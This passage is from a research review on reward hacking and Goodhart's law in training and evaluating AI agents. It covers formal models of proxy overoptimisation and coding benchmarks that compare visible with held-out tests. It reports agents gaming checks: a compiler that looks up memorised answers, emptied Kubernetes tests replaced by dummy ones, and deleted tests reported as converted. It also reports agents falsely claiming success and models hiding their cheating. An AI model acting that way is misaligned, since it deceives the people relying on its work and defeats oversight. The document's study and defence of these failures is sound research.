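A perfect judge has $\rho=1$, so an imperfect one achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the perfect judge's gain. The table gives the gain in standard deviations.

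| Attempts | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |

More selection always helps here, even with a mediocre judge, but the chosen attempt's score increasingly overstates its true value. With a correlation of 0.5 and a thousand attempts, the winner scores 3.24 on the proxy, and its true value is half that. The regressional mechanism by itself therefore disappoints the developer but does no harm.

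An imperfect judge also requires more computing power. For large $N$, it needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ attempts to match what a perfect judge achieves with $N$. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this formula overstates the number of attempts at practical values of $N$. For a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ and $N=4$, it gives 256 attempts, whereas the exact calculation gives about 31.

Correlation is a less reliable guide outside the normal model. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments with small computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 reached only 0.32 of the perfect judge's true score when selecting from 4,096 attempts. Language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 reached 0.74 of it with 32 attempts. The 0.74 may overstate the judges' performance because it compares average scores rather than gains, and even a random choice scores fairly well when many attempts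 are good. But selection depends only on how a judge ranks the attempts, and a judge can rank them well even when its scores fit true quality poorly. When the researchers used rank correlation instead, their predictions for language-model judges had a median error of 4.1 percent.

### Rare but enormous errors

If errors are normally distributed, very large overestimates are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine what happens when large errors are more common. In their model the measure is $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error. They study how the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the attempts with the highest $M$ changes as selection becomes stricter.

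For example, suppose half of an agent's attempts work and are worth 1, and the other half are worth 0. The verifier adds a random error to each attempt's value. The table gives the share of accepted attempts that work, for three error distributions chosen to agree closely at a threshold of 1. In the normal column, the error is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation 2/3. In the exponential column, an error of at least $x$ has probability $e^{-2x}$, and in the power-law column it has probability $1/(1+x)^3$.

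| Lowest score accepted | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% | 57% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | 51% |

To reach a score of 100, a working attempt needs an error of 99 and a broken one an error of 100. Under the normal distribution, the larger error is vastly less likely. Under the power law, it is almost equally likely, so the score no longer separates working attempts from broken ones, and even the strictest selection is hardly better than none. Under the exponential distribution, which lies exactly between these two cases, raising the threshold by one unit removes the same proportion of working and broken attempts, so the mix stays the same.

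El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They obtain the strong form when the measure's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution. In that case, they suggest that keeping a smaller share of the attempts than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. This limit is about half of the attempts for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 percent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, their rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is one attempt in 50 billion.

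The power law in the table only removes the benefit of selection. The outcome is much worse if bad attempts have more erratic scores than good ones. Suppose the working attempts have the normally distributed errors and the broken ones have the power-law errors. At a threshold of 1, 89 percent of the accepted attempts still work, but at a threshold of 10 almost none do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme version, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit even though the average error is zero at every level of quality. Reward hacking could plausibly create this pattern, since honest work tends to get a score close to its true quality, while an attempt that tampers with the grader can get any score.

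Many verifiers only pass or fail an attempt, so no attempt can receive an enormous score, but exploits can still make up a large share of the attempts that pass. If a fraction $s$ of attempts succeeds honestly and a fraction $h$ passes through an exploit, an accepted attempt is honest with probability $s/(s+h)$. With $h$ at 1 percent, that probability is 98 percent when half of all attempts succeed honestly and 33 percent when one in 200 does. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes but doesn't change this probability. A verifier with a rare loophole can therefore be adequate for easy tasks and misleading for hard ones, even if $h$ is the same for both.

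### A proxy that rises while true quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran the best-known experiment on optimising an imperfect measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in their place. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. For best-of-$N$ selection, the large model's score roughly followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ measures how far the selected answers had moved from the language model's original ones and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The decline was milder with larger proxy models and more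 training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the curve in a setting where the true score can be computed exactly. They hid a program made of four simple arithmetic operations and had a computer generate candidates at random. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The learned judge scored candidates using only their length, their operations and which operations were adjacent. A single random candidate had an average true score of 0.079. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by running them raised this to 0.831. When the learned judge was used to choose, the true score peaked near 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.104 at 2,048. In a richer set of about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling, so a decline is common but not inevitable, even with a crude judge.

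Reddy M and Karmakar also had a language model try to persuade a judge to give higher scores, and it failed. But when they searched the same collections of attempts that were not meant to fool the judge for the most overrated ones, they found gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true score. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, and the reward model's score rose while the true score fell by 90 percent. When they kept refitting the reward model on a 10 percent stream of real execution results, the true score ended six times higher than with the fixed one.

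### Why optimisation turns harmful, and when to stop

Statistical models of errors describe selection among finished attempts. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same rise and fall for an agent that changes its policy step by step. They represent each policy $\pi$ by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, counting later steps for less:

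$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The vector $\eta^\pi$ gives how often policy $\pi$ is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. The policy's expected discounted reward is $J_R(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R$, so a reward function is a direction in the space of these vectors, and training moves the policy along it. The vectors for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along it in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower true reward.

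In a simplified two-dimensional example, $x$ is how aggressively a billing service chases late payers, at most 3, and $y$ is the accuracy of its invoices, at most 1. The proxy is the money collected, $x+2y$. Customers dislike being chased, so the true value is $2y-x$.

| Stage | Chasing ($x$) | Accuracy ($y$) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its limit | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
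| Proxy reaches its highest value | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Early training improves accuracy, which raises both measures. Once accuracy can't improve further, the agent can raise the proxy only by chasing harder, which doesn't raise the other measure.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when the proxy gains less than $\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert$ per unit of change in behaviour, where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector and $\theta$ is an upper bound on its angle to the true reward. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so the rule stops training exactly where accuracy reaches its limit.

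The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within that angle. If true value were $2.2x+0.4y$, it would lie at the same angle on the other side of the proxy. Stopping would again leave true value at 1.5, but further training would have raised it to 7. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

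Those experiments covered 30,400 combinations of small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. This share is a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen in a product, since developers don't choose their measures at random. The stopping rule is also difficult to apply to a large agent. Someone must set a bound on how wrong the proxy could be, and the guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward, for example from experts. The developer could then correct the proxy and continue optimising.

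### An agent that influences what it will learn to want

Correcting the proxy while the agent is acting creates another problem if the agent can influence the correction. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it. They prove that such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, refuse to learn, or "learn" things it already knows. It may even choose an action that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it might adopt.

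Suppose the billing agent must ask someone what to aim for. It knows that the head of sales will answer "new customers" and the head of finance will answer "debts collected". The head of sales takes a day to reply, which slightly reduces both results. Apart from that delay, the agent does the same work whichever of them it asks.

| Whom the agent asks | New customers | Debts collected | Score on the aim it receives |
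|---|---|---|---|
| Head of sales | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Head of finance | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Asking finance is better on both counts, but an agent that maximises its eventual score will ask sales, because 8 is more than 4. It knew both answers in advance, so it learns nothing and gives up a day's work to get the easier target.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward only by discovering facts about the environment:

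$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history and $\mu$ ranges over the environments it might be in. The history can change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, but not which reward belongs to that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is provably unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

In the example, the company could decide its priority beforehand and have both managers report it. If the agent considers the two aims equally likely, asking sales is worth 5.5 on average and asking finance 6.5, so it asks finance. This is harder to arrange when the agent learns from users, because its work affects what they ask for and how they respond.

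The proofs concern an agent that plans for future reward, but a similar loop can arise without any planning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the strong form of Goodhart's law even in a very simple simulation of a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually changed the user's preferences. They argue that tests on fixed data can't reveal such a problem, because the data don't change in response to the algorithm. An agent that passes such tests before release may therefore still do harm once users begin to adapt to it.

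### Measuring what training makes more common

A developer who knows that a proxy is hackable still needs to measure which habits training will spread. For example, suppose 10 percent of a coding agent's attempts write special cases for the tests, and that these receive an average reward of 0.9 while the others receive 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, as in simple biological models of inherited traits, the share of attempts with special cases rises to 17 percent after one round and 68 percent after five.

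Rewarding special-casing can also spread other traits that occur with it. If 80 percent of the special-casing attempts end with a confident summary but only 40 percent of the others do, confident summaries become more common even though the verifier does not score them. Penalising the summaries would not remove the reward for special-casing.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers at Apollo developed it with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and verified it empirically on several training set-ups and models. Until now, explanations of why traits spread have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research wants measurements that can test those explanations and help developers find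 the root cause of a misaligned trait.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training favours agents that reason explicitly about how to obtain reward over agents that simply have habits which earn it. It proposes that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely. A habit suited to invoices earns nothing on web pages, but working out what the verifier rewards can earn reward on both. In the model, even reasoning that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. If real training behaves this way, adding more kinds of tasks would improve coverage but also favour agents that look for the verifier's weaknesses.

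## Tests of coding agents on tasks of increasing size

The formal models can't determine how much a fixed evaluation misses as tasks grow. This is convenient to measure in software, because a researcher can write two sets of tests for the same program and show the agent only one. The visible tests serve as the proxy reward, and the held-out tests stand in for the true objective.

### Single features and combinations

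*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built on this plan. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code. The largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that it can run any number of times. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test combines all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

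The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

An agent that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points. The held-out tests are a finite sample, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct.

The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs of OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that can run models from many developers. Most final scores on the visible tests were close to perfect, whatever the agent. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely, and the gap between the two grew with the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run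 in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code.

The trend is weak, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Zhao and colleagues note that some small tasks contain difficult interactions, while some large ones divide neatly into modules.

### Larger programs, the same number of tests

The number of visible tests hardly changes as the tasks grow.

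| Size of task | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

Test density differs most between the JSON parser, which has 45 visible tests, or 30 per thousand lines, and the operating system kernel, which has 36, or one per 3,000 lines. *SpecBench* therefore shows what happens when tasks grow but the number of visible tests does not. It leaves open how many tests would keep the gap constant. An average long task would need about 470 visible tests to match the density of the short ones. That would be too few if most faults lie in interactions that multiply faster than the features, as the combinatorial argument assumes, but more than enough if a few end-to-end tests caught most faults.

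The short and long tasks also differ in language and kind of program. Seven of the nine short tasks are in Python, and none of the long ones are. The long tasks include compilers, an emulator and a JavaScript engine, nearly all in C, where one part of a program can easily corrupt another's memory. These differences, rather than length, may explain some of the trend.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the measure. They added visible tests that combined features, first in simple combinations and then in ones about as hard as the held-out tests. On the database task, the simpler combinations cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They argue that richer tests help an agent that could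 do the work but had no signal to do it. On tightly connected code that the agent finds hard to get right, extra tests can impose conflicting requirements.

The held-out score is a safer measure for this comparison than the gap between the visible and held-out scores, because changing the visible tests also changes the visible score. Suppose an agent passes every visible test and 65 percent of the held-out ones. If harder visible tests lower its visible score to 74 percent, the gap falls from 35 points to 9 even though the program is no better.

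A much larger program can have a small gap if its developers test it thoroughly. Under continuous human supervision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler and checked it against an established suite of more than 900 programs. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for unsupervised agents using one of the search methods was 55 points. This is only one case, and the supervision may have mattered as much as the tests.

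Almost all of the remaining gap arose because the suite checks that correct programs run correctly but not that the compiler rejects incorrect ones. The new compiler accepted duplicate variable definitions and function calls with too many arguments, a flaw that more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

Writing thousands of checks is practical when an existing program already provides the right answers. *SWE-Marathon*, a set of 20 long software projects by Desai and colleagues, includes a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The reference solution for that task has about 216,000 lines and the test suite has about 3,600 tests, or roughly 17 per thousand lines. Another task compares an agent's Java tool with an existing one on 68,186 responses. The online storage service task has 22 tests and an optional inspection of the service's interface.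 Developers of an original product have no earlier version to copy answers from, so they must decide what each answer should be.

### More attempts at the same task

In *SpecBench*, giving the agent longer to work did not close the gap under any of the three search methods tested. In each, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to continue from. One method always revised the latest version, one kept the version with the best visible score, and the third, AIDE, explored several branches and extended the most promising. The worst gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew. No method was safest for every agent, since AIDE gave Codex its best held-out scores but gave OpenCode its largest gap.

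The C compiler task shows how a search can discard good work. In one run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing and instead looked up each answer in a table, which Codex had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The lookup program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

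An earlier study by the same team better isolates the effect of search. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the kernel alone, and the true measure was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the proxy but not on the true measure rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The tasks and measures stayed the same, so the extra optimisation was enough to widen the gap between proxy and true performance, much as the formal results on imperfect measures predict.

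The team also had agents review their own history for signs that they were exploiting the benchmark. A review after every new best score reduced the rate of false improvement on kernels from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. On a second set of tasks, in which agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, the same review raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

### Exploits and unfinished work

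Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, so the term covers both memorised answers and much more ordinary faults. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common problem was that each feature had its own code, which was not connected to the code for other features. One database program could join tables and could group rows, but its grouping code did not recognise columns that came from a join. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

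An agent trying to do the whole job could have produced the same program, since connecting the parts is often the hardest work. The experiment with added tests helps to distinguish hacking from inability. If the agent could do the work but the visible tests did not reward it, adding the missing tests should close the gap, as happened on the database task. Where the gap barely moved, the agents probably could not do the work. The memorised compiler is a clearer case of hacking, because the search rejected a more genuine version that was available.

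The supervised compiler's failure to reject invalid programs is better described as an omission, since it involved no trick. A zero gap can also be misleading, because some compilers in *SpecBench* did not work at all and so failed both sets of tests.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one body of code, such as upgrading an interpreter for the programming language Lua from one version to the next. The agent has two to four hours for each step and always continues from its own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8 percent of the steps but completed only 18.5 percent of its attempts at whole tasks. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2 percent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 percent of those that followed a failure.

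Lack of time explains few of the failures. Only 12 percent of the failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52 percent of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26 percent, it listed specific shortcomings and stopped anyway. Agents usually stopped when the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. One agent's page-layout engine incorrectly sized "floats", which are elements that text wraps around. The engine passed both checks of float layout in the public tests, but the hidden tests had 22 such checks.

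A narrow measure can do harm even when the agent doesn't exploit it, because the agent uses it to decide when to stop. Tests that the agent writes itself are a weak remedy, since they repeat its misreading of the specification. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed mainly in that the agent checked its work against something independent, such as a published test suite or the original application.

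Deliberate exploits become common in some long tasks. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs of *SWE-Marathon*, covering 13 combinations of model and agent software. A language model helped to read each record and rate how suspicious it was. In 13.8 percent of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2 percent it submitted work that contained one. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks and completed them on 10.

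Some of the most explicit exploits occurred in the Kubernetes rewrite. A submission had to pass at least 3,000 tests and fail none to succeed. After about 25 steps, one agent concluded that the honest task was infeasible. It then made the build process empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. Exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as much text as honest attempts at the same task.

### Protecting the verifier

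None of the 132 finished exploits in *SWE-Marathon* earned any reward. Before release, the developers used other agents to look for ways to cheat and fixed 12 exploits found this way. During scoring, the verifiers check for altered tests and tools, forbidden copies of existing software, and answers prepared in advance.

This success rate applies only to the exploits that the audit identified, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They say the audit would miss silent overfitting to the visible tests, which is the fault *SpecBench* measures best.

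The verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* treat everything the agent writes as potentially hostile. They rebuild the program from its source code and run it under an account that can neither change the score nor read the expected answers. They use fresh inputs or altered versions of published tests, so memorised answers fail. They also search for existing software that the agent may have passed off as its own. A trivial or unchanged program can't pass their checks. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of the verifiers. In one attack, a program stored its answers to repeated inputs and so appeared to run a cryptographic function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input for every timed call.

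These defences add to metric complexity but not to evaluation coverage. They ensure that work which passes an existing check has the quality the check tests for, but they don't test for any other qualities. No defence against tampering would have revealed that the supervised compiler accepted invalid programs. A large task may therefore need both more checks of the work and more protection for each check.

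Exploits are also difficult to count reliably, and asking the agent is a poor method. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not always admit to them, and they called the behaviour wrong in under half of cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in existing command-line tasks, so that a program can count how often agents use them without a human or model as judge. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but does not include others an agent may find.

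### Whether better agents hack more

In early experiments in 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty proxies for the true reward in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks between about a hundred and ten thousand times larger. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability increased, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at some level of capability.

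One of the sudden drops occurred in a task where a car had to join a busy highway. The true objective was mainly to keep the average journey time short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the stranded car also raised the average journey time. The smaller networks' behavior would have given little warning of this.

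The pattern doesn't hold for every proxy. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so both the proxy reward and the game score rose. However, some agents found a bug that let them survive without moving.

In *SpecBench*, by contrast, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had some. The results probably differ because the traffic agents, like the CoastRunners boat, learned only from the proxy. A language model can also use the specification and its general knowledge, and a stronger model can make better use of both.

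The *SpecBench* comparison is weak evidence of how willing models are to cheat. Nearly all the models reached the same visible scores, so the gap mostly reflects how much of each model's software worked. A weak model can have a large gap because it can't connect the parts of its software.

Direct counts of exploits don't follow capability closely. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7, another leading model, did so in 0.5 percent. M2.7, from the smaller developer MiniMax, submitted none. The software around the model also mattered. Among the failures that Desai and colleagues classified, hacking accounted for 24 percent when GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and 57 percent when it ran in Terminus 2, a simpler open-source agent.

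The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using.

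Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs. Some of the most capable models cheat very little on these tests, but the grouping by company suggests that training choices matter as well as ability.

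Results from OpenAI's models support this reading. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81 percent for the same model on coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. No program can both follow the description and pass the tests, so the right response is to report the conflict. GPT-6.2 Sol, a later model in the series, cheated in 1.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. The evaluations are too different to compare the rates directly, but high capability evidently does not determine whether a model cheats often or rarely.

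Instructions and examples can also change how often the same model cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Testing one agent alone may therefore understate the risk on a large job divided among many agents.

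Tests designed to tempt agents do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, the agent removed a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted. The 2 percent figure does not show how often agents would cheat if users routinely gave them projects as long as those in *SWE-Marathon*, because severe misreporting is a narrower category than cheating and most everyday requests are much smaller than those projects.

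## Expert grading and scoring criteria for complex work

Held-out tests can reveal only faults that a program can detect. For tasks such as giving medical advice, doing a research project or designing a chart, experts have to define good work and then judge each attempt. When they do this carefully, some tasks need hundreds of criteria, and the experts reject much of the work that passes automatic tests.

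### Criteria per task

The answer key for a maths problem usually has one item, so a verifier only needs to compare the agent's final answer with it.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that HealthBench tests language models on 5,000 health conversations and that its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain roughly ten criteria per conversation. For a message about chest pain, the criteria might include recommending emergency care and asking about other symptoms.

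*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a much larger task: reproducing the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Human experts need at least several days for each paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 416 per paper. Each rubric is a tree in which broad requirements branch into narrower ones, with the criteria at the ends. The trees range from 94 to 2,551 nodes. Half have 236 nodes or fewer, while five contain 65 percent of all the nodes.

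These counts are only a rough measure of metric complexity because they depend on how finely the writers divide each requirement. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until they estimated that an expert could check each criterion in under 15 minutes. A 30-minute limit would have produced fewer criteria without changing what counts as a successful reproduction. Criteria also differ in size. One requires a result to hold for every combination of model, dataset and training method, but another writer might have made each combination a separate criterion.

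Many of the criteria exist to give partial credit. Some check whether the results match the paper, others whether the experiment ran, and others whether the code looks correct. Matching the results would be enough to define success, but almost every early attempt would then score close to zero. The additional criteria show progress, though they mostly check steps toward the same result.

A count of criteria also leaves out the weights. The rubric writers gave each node a weight relative to its neighbours, and the score is a weighted average calculated from the bottom of the tree up. Changing one weight near the top can therefore affect the score more than adding a hundred criteria at the bottom. Suppose a criterion has a quarter of the weight within an experiment, the experiment has a third of the weight within a contribution, and the contribution has half of the weight within the paper.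 That criterion is worth 1/24 of the score, or about 4 percent.

A large task can also need very few grading criteria. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, note that a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, gives a sound and repeatable verdict. A proof may take months to find and run to thousands of lines, but a single check decides whether it is valid. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement is the intended one. The number of criteria therefore depends less on the amount of work than on whether anyone can reduce success to a condition a program can test.

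### The cost of careful grading

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, review and approve, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train others to write rubrics of the same quality. Grading a single attempt took an expert tens of hours.

They therefore built a judge from a language model. For each criterion, the judge receives the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranks as most relevant, and decides whether the attempt passes. The researchers compared its decisions with human grades for attempts at five papers. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human graders on 83 percent of the criteria and cost about $66 per attempt. One based on the larger o1 agreed on 84 percent and cost about $830. These models are from early 2025, and newer judges may do better.

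An error rate of 17 percent distorts scores even if the errors fall evenly. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and the judge is wrong about 17 percent of those an attempt meets and 17 percent of those it doesn't. An attempt that meets 20 percent of the criteria then scores about 30 percent, and one that meets 80 percent scores about 70. The better attempt still scores higher, so the judge remains useful for choosing between them. Training is riskier because an agent can learn which kinds of false claim the judge accepts, so the errors may not fall evenly. Starace and colleagues leave it to future work to test the judge on attempts designed to fool it.

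The researchers also protected the measure by hiding the rubric from agents. They reran each submission on a fresh machine so that an agent could not pass off numbers it had typed in as experimental results, and they disqualified 10 of 646 runs because the agents had used forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code.

A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code, without running it, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85 percent. The o1 agent scored 43.4 percent on this version and 24.4 percent on the full one. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version loses considerable information about whether the experiments worked.

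### Code that passes tests but fails review

The evaluation group METR has twice compared automatic tests with expert review of the same agent-written changes to established open-source projects. A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main version.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all the original developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged none ready to merge.

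Only four of the 15 changes passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. Apart from faults in the main function, these problems were about as common in the changes that failed the tests. In this small sample, passing the tests gave almost no information about a change's own tests, documentation, formatting, typing or readability and maintainability.

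The tests covered only part of the job. The agent did not exploit them, because it never saw them, and METR excluded attempts in which it had found the human solution online. METR warns that optimising for this kind of score could increase reward hacking without making agents correspondingly more useful.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

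| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 15, by one model, in two projects | 296, by five models, in three projects |
| Average length of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four maintainers |
| Result | None ready to merge, including the four that passed the tests | About half of those that passed the tests not ready to merge |
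| What the tests missed | Missing tests and documentation, formatting errors, code that was hard to maintain, one faulty main function | Poor code quality, damage to other code, problems not actually fixed |

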